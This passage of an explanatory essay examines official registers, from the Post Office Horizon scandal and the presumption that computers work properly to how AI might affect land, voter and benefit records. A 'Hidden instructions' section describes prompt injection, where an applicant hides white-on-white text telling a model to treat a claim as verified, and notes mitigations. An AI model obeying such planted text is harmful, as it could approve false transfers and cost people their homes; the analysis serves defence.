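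Criminal courts relied on the same kind of record. Seema Misra ran a post office in Surrey, where Horizon showed about £74,000 missing. Her lawyers asked for data that might reveal a fault but did not get all of it. In 2010 a jury convicted her of theft, and she went to prison while pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

As Dillon reports in *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal*, faults in the Horizon system led to more than 900 wrongful convictions. The Post Office brought most of the prosecutions itself. The total does not include every doubtful case. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports that the government's benefits department prosecuted about 100 more sub-postmasters and has been slow to review those cases.

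### How the law came to trust the computer

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone using computer evidence in a criminal trial to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the output. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, thought this was burdensome and did little good, since most errors were obvious or came from data entry. Parliament repealed the section in 1999. Courts then presumed under the common law that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not.

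The prosecution had to prove theft or false accounting beyond reasonable doubt, but in practice it could present Horizon's balance and leave the defendant to find evidence of a fault. According to an article in Computer Weekly, such evidence is unlikely to be available without access to the system. Fujitsu and the Post Office had that access, while sub-postmasters had only a screen and some printouts.

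Besides the presumption, another cause was that the Post Office knew about problems with Horizon and failed to disclose them to defendants. Section 69 might not have prevented this, because courts had accepted quite weak evidence that a machine worked. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords let a store detective vouch for a shop's tills, and a Post Office or Fujitsu employee could probably have vouched for Horizon in the same way. A stronger rule would also have to give the defence access to fault logs and records of changes.

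### The review of the presumption

The government asked for views in January 2025 through the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), and its main worry was delay. DIGIT notes that a fraud case can involve thousands of digital documents, and that proving every device works could slow prosecutions. This is a serious objection to a rule covering every text message, but a weaker one when a computer's calculation is the main evidence that a crime took place.

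Baroness Chakrabarti tried twice in the House of Lords in early 2026 to change the law. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records her first attempt, in February, when she proposed bringing back section 69. She withdrew the proposal but urged the minister to change the law at a later stage of the same bill. Her second proposal, in March, was more flexible, removing the presumption but still admitting computer evidence if nobody challenged it or could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. She also withdrew this proposal, trusting the minister to deal with the problem through court rules instead.

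During the March debate, Lord Arbuthnot read from a letter in which the minister had compared other countries' rules on digital evidence. According to Parallel Parliament, France requires proof that the evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication. Arbuthnot said these countries' criminal courts had not stopped functioning. Baroness Kidron asked how defendants could challenge a system they could not inspect. New court rules will need to give them a way to do so if the rules are to help people like Misra.

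The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) show that the committee approved draft rules on computer evidence for ministers to discuss with these peers. The committee also warned of "potentially severe consequences" if prosecutors had to prove in every case that the computer worked. Its next set of rules, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), came in June and did not change the part on hearsay, which the draft concerned. Arbuthnot expects the presumption itself to survive even if the committee adopts the draft.

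### Who had to prove the error, and who paid

A homeowner who claims an indemnity has to challenge an official record, as did sub-postmasters who disputed shortfalls. The homeowner must show that the register contains a mistake that caused her a loss. She can usually do this with her own evidence, for example by proving that the signature on a transfer is not hers. She does not have to explain how the forgery got through the registry's checks, whereas the sub-postmasters Castleton and Misra had to find the fault inside somebody else's software.

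HM Land Registry pays compensation when its record is wrong, which gives it some reason to prevent mistakes, although the sums are small compared with its income. By contrast, the Post Office collected money from sub-postmasters when Horizon wrongly showed a loss. This arrangement would have been bad even if nobody at the Post Office had stolen or lied, because each false shortfall that a sub-postmaster paid looked like a recovered debt.

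Compensation came late and mostly from taxpayers. In 2019 the Post Office paid £57.75 million to settle a lawsuit by 555 claimants, but most of the money went on their legal costs and funding. Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions in 2024, and the government offered each person whose conviction had been overturned a choice of £600,000 or a full assessment. By the summer of 2025, total redress had passed £1 billion. The Post Office had meanwhile spent more than £100 million defending its position, according to a speech by Lord Beamish recorded on Parallel Parliament. He said it was now opposing the first appeal over Capture, a faulty accounting program that some branches used before Horizon. The woman who was convicted has died, and her elderly husband is still waiting for the result.

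The proposed reforms would do little for a homeowner in dispute with an automated registry, because the draft rules cover only criminal trials. If she said the registry's software had lost her objection to a sale, and the system's log had no record of one, the case would normally go to a civil court. Arbuthnot asked the minister to change the civil rules as well.

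## What changes when AI keeps the register

The English land register and Horizon differed mostly in who could correct a wrong record and who paid for the mistake. The table compares all nine cases on the same five questions.

| Case | Who writes the entry? | Whose evidence counts? | Who can change it? | How does an error get corrected? | Who pays for the error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buenos Aires, Rwanda and Benin | Land officials, with neighbours' help in Rwanda and Benin | Occupants in Buenos Aires; neighbours in Rwanda and Benin | The land office, once the holder has paid the fees | Costly legal steps in Buenos Aires; a village committee in Benin | Mostly holders |
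| Native American allotment and Cambodia | Federal agents; land officials | The agent's opinion; the state's own claim | The national government | Complaints to the same government | Mostly people who lost land |
| Mexico's Procede | Federal surveyors and registry | Members of the village assembly | The assembly, except for the outer boundary | Agrarian office and courts | People the assembly left out |
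| India's land records | Clerks and contractors' staff | Old registers and papers | Revenue officials; for a time in Telangana, a software company's operators | Repeated applications or a lawsuit | Farmers who lose loans and payments |
| Brazil's CAR | The landholder | The landholder's own drawing | The landholder or state agencies | Official review, often years later | Neighbours with overlapping claims |
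| Household databases in Haryana and Telangana | Data-entry operators and matching software | Linked government databases | Officials above the village | Visits to the district office | Families who go without benefits |
| Voter rolls in India and the US | Election officials, using software flags | Old rolls; federal databases | Registration officers; county clerks | Documents, hearings and appeals | Voters who miss an election |
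| Credit files and Chinese village scores | Lenders and bureaus; village cadres | Lenders' reports; cadres' observations | The bureau; the cadre | A dispute with whoever keeps the file | Mostly the person described |
| England and Wales | Registry staff and software; Horizon | Deeds; Horizon's balance | The registry or a court; Fujitsu | Rectification; years of litigation | The registry; sub-postmasters, then taxpayers |

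Local people mostly gained where somebody who knew the place gave evidence before an entry took effect. In Rwanda, neighbours walked the boundaries, and in Benin, villagers settled their disputes before setting the cornerstones. People mostly lost where the entry took effect first and they had to disprove it from a distance, as happened to pensioners in Haryana. The land registry in England and Wales also protects people by compensating them for mistakes nobody caught in time.

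This pattern does not prove that local evidence caused the gains. No developer was seeking the land in Benin, but one wanted Boeung Kak, so a village vote there might have changed little. Local people also have different interests. Mexico's assemblies kept control of their lists, and some used that control to exclude relatives who had farmed the common land for years.

AI played little or no part in most of these outcomes. It could change future ones because it can take over work that still needed a person, mainly reading old documents and judging claims. Researchers disagree about who would gain.

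### Could AI spread power?

The hopeful argument is that AI might make it even cheaper to register land rights. *Land tenure governance in the first decades of the 21st century*, a review of 18 countries in Africa and Asia, found that governments had registered individual rights to customary and community land cost-effectively, with more rights going to women in a number of countries. *Artificial Intelligence in Cadastre* (2026), a review of 79 studies, describes software that finds names, parcel numbers and dates in scanned deeds. A registry could use such software to list a grazing right or a widow's share that no clerk had time to type in.

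In *AI Opportunities for Cadastre in Support of Integrated Land Administration*, Nunes, Camboim and Duarte (2025) see AI as an opportunity for Brazil's poorer municipalities, many of which lack the means to keep their land records current. A group at the Federal University of Viçosa is developing a chatbot to answer residents' questions about property tax and zoning.

People could also use AI to challenge a registry. *Seeing Like a Data Structure*, an essay that builds on Scott's work, argues that modern technology "lets us all see like a state" and that AI gives everyone the power to act on what they see. Villagers could photograph their papers, map their fields and draft an appeal without paying a surveyor or a lawyer.

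The weakest step in the argument is from recording a right to having officials respect it. *Reformatting the Commons* (2026), based on fieldwork around Bamako in Mali and near the Ghanaian cities of Kumasi and Koforidua, found that digital land records remained largely disconnected from customary tenure, although officials, especially in Mali, had tried to involve customary authorities. Doumbia and Narh, in *African land digitalisation outcomes for vulnerable social groups*, introduce studies from five African countries where reformers promoted digitisation as a technical solution to inefficiency, insecurity and conflict. Even if a better form records a herder's right, a court may not enforce it against a landowner.

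Help with appeals has a similar limit. A language model could have written Ram Chander a clear complaint in minutes, but he had already complained to several offices. The operator in front of him could see that he was alive, but the operator had no power to change the entry.

AI may also work worst for small groups. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi explain in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that developers train models to perform well on average, accepting worse results in rare situations to get better ones in common situations. This hurts people who have little presence in the training data, and the model may give no sign that its answer is unreliable. A seasonal right described in a minority language is one such rare situation.

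The same tools can also strengthen the office that owns them. Nunes and colleagues trained a model to classify buildings as homes, shops or factories from street-level images. They hope this will make property taxes fairer, but they also describe image recognition as a way to detect irregular construction. A family without a building permit might prefer the old, incomplete register because it is less likely to expose them.

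### Could AI concentrate power?

Rulers have needed clerks to keep their registers, and a clerk can refuse an order, delay it or warn the person it concerns. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes a similar argument about states in general. It argues that people influence a government explicitly, such as by voting, and implicitly, because the government needs them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI can replace people in these roles, the government has less reason to keep them content, even if elections continue.

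Kulveit and colleagues compare this future to states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on taxpayers and tend to be less responsive to them. They add that AI officials, if their owners can control them, would not "challenge authority based on personal convictions".

A government that wants to remove a group from a register can already use ordinary software to match records and change entries in bulk, but it has needed people to read difficult documents and weigh conflicting evidence. AI could do much of that work too, leaving fewer people in a position to object. In Boone County, Missouri, Brianna Lennon realised that a supposed non-citizen was a citizen because she recognised her colleague's initials on his registration form. An automated process might never have checked the form.

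Some people welcome this loss of resistance. Farrell and Shalizi quote Dean Ball, who became the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, predicting that managers would say "jump" and up to millions of agents would ask "how high?" Ball connected this to the theory that the president should fully control the executive branch.

The weak step is the assumption that officials' discretion usually protected the public. Federal agents used theirs to decide which Native Americans were "competent", and some of Telangana's local officials recorded land that did not exist. Kulveit and colleagues accept that AI could reduce low-level corruption. The nine cases also contain few examples of clerks who stopped an abuse. Missouri's clerks complained, but many of West Bengal's registration officers seem to have carried out instructions that they barely understood. (Successful refusals may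 leave little trace, so they could be more common than these cases suggest.)

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues, like others who predict a gradual loss of human control, assume uninterrupted technological progress. The objection is relevant to their conclusion that humanity could lose its influence permanently, but less so to registers, because today's models can already read most deeds and compare them with other records.

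### Do institutions set the pace?

Farrell and Shalizi think both hopes and fears about AI rest on too simple a picture of bureaucracy. They treat AI as a "social technology" that, like markets and bureaucracies, works by reducing complicated facts to simple categories. The choice of categories creates winners and losers. In nineteenth-century Chicago, for example, grain merchants introduced standard grades so that buyers did not have to inspect every load. The owners of grain elevators then mixed good grain with poorer grain until the blend just qualified for a higher grade. Farmers felt cheated but found it hard to fight a system that looked technical.

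Much of the coordination in an office also comes from officials adjusting to their superiors, subordinates and peers, rather than from orders from the top. Farrell and Shalizi point out that provincial officials in China learned to manipulate the economic statistics their superiors judged them by. If those superiors turn to reports written by language models, officials can tailor the documents the models use. Farrell and Shalizi accept that AI might still strengthen the centre, but think the result will depend on details nobody can work out in advance.

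In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations will change more slowly and so limit how fast its effects are felt. They also see a widening gap between tasks whose answers are easy to verify, where AI has advanced rapidly, and open-ended tasks. Registry work includes both. Anyone can check a transcription against the deed, but there is no similarly easy way to check a decision about which of two brothers inherited a field.

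Land registries have so far been slow to change. *Towards intelligent land administration systems* (Hosseini, Atazadeh and Rajabifard, 2025) reviewed 244 papers and found some uses of AI still at an early stage. HM Land Registry fell far short of its automation target for 2025.

But slow institutions do not necessarily protect people, because some of their parts move faster than others. India's Election Commission switched on its discrepancy software a few weeks before the draft rolls were due, while the tribunals that hear West Bengal's appeals may need years. Telangana abolished its village revenue officers one month before it opened its new portal. In both cases the centre acted quickly and correcting mistakes took longer. This would probably not surprise Kapoor and colleagues, who say that institutions need serious reform and call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.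 The gap in speed supports the worry about concentrated power, and it arose without any advanced AI.

### One model's mistake, repeated everywhere

A model can make the same mistake wherever it processes the same kind of document, whereas village clerks' mistakes differ from village to village. Asking the model to check its own work may not help much.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) tested this with forecasting questions. If *n* forecasters are equally good and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is *ρ*, they are worth as much as

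*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent forecasters. The average correlation between copies of the same model was 0.679, so ten copies were worth 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.679), or about 1.4 forecasters. Adding more copies would hardly help, because the result can never exceed 1 ÷ *ρ*, which is about 1.5. A market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than a single copy working alone (70.2%).

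Suppose a model misreads 2% of a registry's million entries, and a second copy with the same error rate checks them. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong about 400 entries. With a correlation of 0.679, both would be wrong about 13,700. Some of these errors would still be caught because the two copies gave different wrong answers. The correlation may be higher or lower for deeds than for forecasts.

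Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Forecasting probably exaggerates the problem, because an unexpected event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) avoided this difficulty by comparing 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions with known answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them, so better models may not solve the problem.

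Jo (2026) cautions in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that how much excess agreement researchers find between models depends on how much they would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions they include. A registry can avoid much of this argument by measuring how many of the first model's mistakes a second model catches on the registry's own documents, and how many a person catches.

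Several offices could also make the same error about someone. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms hiring for the same job, each of which interviewed a quarter of the applicants. If the firms had chosen at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of them may have been poor candidates by any standard, but a bank, a ration office and an electoral office that used similar models could all misread one person's papers.

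Registries using fixed rules have already repeated the same error across many entries, as when Haryana's software marked living people as dead. The risk that AI models could do the same is inferred from experiments. A repeated mistake is easier to correct than thousands of separate ones, because once somebody finds it, the registry can search for every affected entry and correct them together.

### Boundaries drawn from images

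*Delineate Anything Flow* (2025) presents an AI system that mapped field boundaries across Ukraine for 2024. But an image shows hedges, ditches and changes of crop, which may not match where someone's rights end. Two sisters may each own half of one wheat field, and one farmer may grow three crops on a single parcel. The image also doesn't show rights such as grazing animals after the harvest.

*Artificial Intelligence in Cadastre* explains that drone mapping generally captures only boundaries with visible physical markers, and invisible ones need extra work. *Farmland Extent and Visible Boundary Mapping from 1 m NAIP Imagery* (2026) maps farmland from aerial photographs and warns that its map "should not be presented as a cadastral substitute". Legal boundaries can cross land that looks uniform, and software may be unable to infer them from images alone.

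A common accuracy score can hide this failure. It divides the area that both the software's map and the true map mark as farmland by the area that either map marks as farmland. Suppose two families own adjoining fields of one hectare each, and the software marks both hectares as farmland but draws them as one field. The score is 100%, although one family's parcel has disappeared. A registry needs other tests that count the parcels and measure how far each boundary is from its true position.

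*Delineate Anything v2* (2026) describes a newer global model for mapping fields and explains that many earlier systems merged neighbouring parcels that looked alike. Governments use parcel maps to check farmers' subsidy claims, so such an error could cost a farmer money even if the land register didn't change.

Titling programmes already use such tools. El Husseini's *Hybrid Pre-Vectorization Approaches to Produce Accurate, Precise Maps* gives a vendor's account of using machine learning to mark boundaries faster in Zambia. In *Accelerating Participatory Land Rights Mapping with Smartlandmaps Tools*, Stöcker, Degbelo and colleagues tested automatic boundary extraction at an urban and a rural site in Benin, as part of mapping with the community. They compared the software's outlines with outlines people had traced on a screen, and checked the accuracy of the data against satellite-positioning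 measurements on the ground.

The technical limits are therefore well documented, but the claim that someone will lose land because of an AI-drawn boundary is still an inference. The risk depends largely on when residents see the map. Neighbours can correct the line between the two sisters if surveyors bring the map to the village as a draft, but if the registry records it first, one sister has to prove that an invisible boundary exists.

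### Invented entries, forgeries and floods of claims

A language model may fill a gap with something plausible. If damp has destroyed a surname on an old deed, the model might supply a common local one, and a checker would have no obvious reason to doubt it. A clerk could do the same, but a checker would at least have reason to question a blank or an odd spelling.

HM Land Registry and a working group of European land registrars both recognise this risk, but neither has reported an invented entry reaching a register, so this failure remains a prediction. A registry could test for it by giving the software pages with parts blanked out and counting how often it fills them in.

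AI will probably also make forged deeds and identity papers cheaper to produce. HM Land Registry's fraud figures do not show how many forgeries involved AI. As with invented entries, it is reasonable to expect this danger, but registry data do not yet show it.

The evidence about floods of claims is better. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has said that language models and AI agents are complicating the surge in complaints it receives about credit reports, though nobody has separated AI's contribution from that of credit repair companies.

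Automated claims could overwhelm land registers too. The Brazilian state of Maranhão has two permanent employees to check entries in the rural register. If each can check 20 a day, a program that filed 41 new claims a day would make the backlog grow even if nobody else applied. The registry could use software to review claims automatically, but dishonest applicants could then try to fool the software.

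### Hidden instructions

A language model receives its operator's instructions and the document it is reading as one stream of text, so it might follow an instruction that an applicant has hidden in the document. For example, an applicant could add a sentence in white letters on a white page saying to treat the claim as verified. A human clerk would not see the sentence, or would find it suspicious.

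This weakness is familiar in language models, but the claim that someone could exploit it in a particular registry's system is an inference. Farrell and Shalizi report that people are already trying to influence models through their training text, and they expect officials to shape the documents that models read.

The damage would depend on what the model is allowed to do. If it only transcribes deeds and a separate team compares the results with the originals, a hidden instruction may produce one strange entry that somebody notices. If the model can approve a transfer in a conclusive register, somebody could lose their house because of the same instruction. Registries can limit the danger by not letting the software that reads applicants' files change entries.

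### Vendors and signatures

Registries depended on vendors well before they used language models. Telangana would not release its vendor's household-matching code, and sub-postmasters could not inspect Horizon. With AI, a vendor may also replace the model, and the new version may read the same deed differently. To explain a disputed entry years later, the registry would need to know which version produced it and still be able to run that version.

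Some of this dependence is avoidable. The code and trained model for Delineate Anything are public, so a mapping agency can run the system itself. Farrell and Shalizi suggest more generally that small, cheap language models would encourage a less centralised economy than one in which only the largest models work well.

Digital signatures rely on mathematical problems meant to be too hard for a forger to solve. A powerful enough quantum computer could solve the problems behind the most widely used methods, and new mathematics, which AI may help find, could also weaken those methods. In August 2024 the American standards agency NIST published its first standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

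The danger to registries is an inference, but they increasingly rely on cryptography to show who signed a deed. HM Land Registry accepts electronic signatures on deeds without a witness, and Jharkhand's revenue officers must digitally sign each land entry. If someone could forge such a signature, a false deed would pass the same check as a real one, and there might be no witness to contradict it. Registries can prepare by moving to newer standards and keeping independent evidence of when they received each document. Re-signing an old file with a stronger method helps only if the registry does it before anyone can forge the original signature.

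### Government agents, and registers for agents

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps and can operate other software. Governments have begun to use agents, mostly outside registries. Farrell and Shalizi write that Elon Musk's DOGE project, which cut American federal agencies, applied language models and agents to open-ended tasks, "often very badly". They also report that a senior Pentagon official wants employees to use agents to check proposed actions against the national defence strategy.

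These examples are little evidence of how well an agent would maintain a land register, a job with narrower tasks and clearer rules. HM Land Registry's AI assistant searches guidance for staff, who still make the decisions. Rajasthan's planned SMART system would go further and help decide who should receive benefits, though the state has described it as machine learning, not an agent.

Consistency may be harder to achieve than accuracy. Farrell and Shalizi warn that language models can give people radically different answers because of small differences in how they phrase a question. Two neighbours with identical claims to a pension should get the same decision even if one writes better Hindi. A registry could test an agent by submitting the same claim in many wordings and comparing the decisions.

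People will also use AI agents to file claims, and registries will want to know whom the agents represent. A register of AI agents could give each agent an identifier and name a person or company responsible for its actions. The register would help a registry trace a thousand false claims to one source if the identifiers were hard to steal or forge.

But an agent register would raise the same five questions as any other. If only large companies could afford to enter their agents, a villager using a free model might lose the help described in the hopeful argument. A wrong entry could also lead people to blame an innocent person for somebody else's claims. For most registries it would probably be simpler to identify the person who makes a claim, whatever software they use, and to limit how many claims one person can file without a review. Neither this nor an agent register would stop criminals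 who use stolen identities.

### Comparing the safeguards

A local veto works best before the first entry is made in the register. Kef reports that in March 2026 two communities in Sierra Leone, Mapaki and Rogbere, held ceremonies to sign boundaries they had agreed under a government pilot. Chiefs, landowners and land users took part, and the government plans to build a national title register on such agreements. The procedure used no AI, but it would let a community catch an AI-drawn boundary that followed the wrong hedge. Mexico's experience suggests that it protects people less well against their own chiefs. A sensible arrangement would let the community reject a proposed outer boundary and give each person inside it a separate right of appeal.

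Paper records help against invented entries and broken signatures, because a forger who attacks the database still has to alter or remove the original. They work only if the law lets people use them, and Karnataka abolished its handwritten registers. Thieves took Jharkhand's maps from a single office, so keeping copies in several places, including the village, would be safer. Paper records don't help a family like Palle Venkataiah's, which never had any documents.

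Notifying people before changing their records costs little and catches many kinds of error, since people can spot an error without knowing whether a model, a clerk or a forger caused it. When Haryana asked people to confirm their details before starting a pension, about 10% declined because something was wrong. The state would probably have learned that it had wrongly recorded many pensioners as dead if it had contacted them before stopping their money.

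The rule for unanswered notices matters just as much. India's voter revision and Brazil's land order treat a missing reply as grounds to remove or suspend an entry. That clears a backlog quickly, but it penalises people who are away, cannot read the notice or never receive it. For benefits and votes, a safer rule would keep the existing entry until an official has found evidence against it, although some payments would then go to dead pensioners for a few more months.

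Independent appeals need enough capacity to keep up with the software's flags, and West Bengal's tribunals lacked that capacity. A government could require election officials to send out flags no faster than local officers and tribunals can deal with them. This would slow the cleaning of the rolls, which is a real drawback after two decades of neglect, but officials could begin with the flags that have the strongest evidence, such as a confirmed death.

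Indemnity gives the registry a financial reason to use the other safeguards. Let *c* be the cost of checking an entry, *p* the chance that the check prevents a harmful mistake, *L* the resulting loss and *s* the share of that loss the registry pays. Checking saves the registry money if

*c* < *s* × *p* × *L*.

Suppose a check costs £5 per entry and prevents a £200,000 loss once in every 10,000 entries. It prevents an average of £20 in losses per entry, so it is worthwhile for society. A registry that pays the whole loss also saves money by checking, but one that pays only a fifth saves £4 for every £5 it spends and has a financial reason to skip the check. Haryana's pensioners bore the immediate loss themselves, so the state had little financial reason to look for living people it had recorded as dead.

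Public officials respond to more than money, and compensation works better for some losses than for others. A state can pay a missed pension late, with interest, but a voter whose appeal succeeds after polling day has still missed the election.
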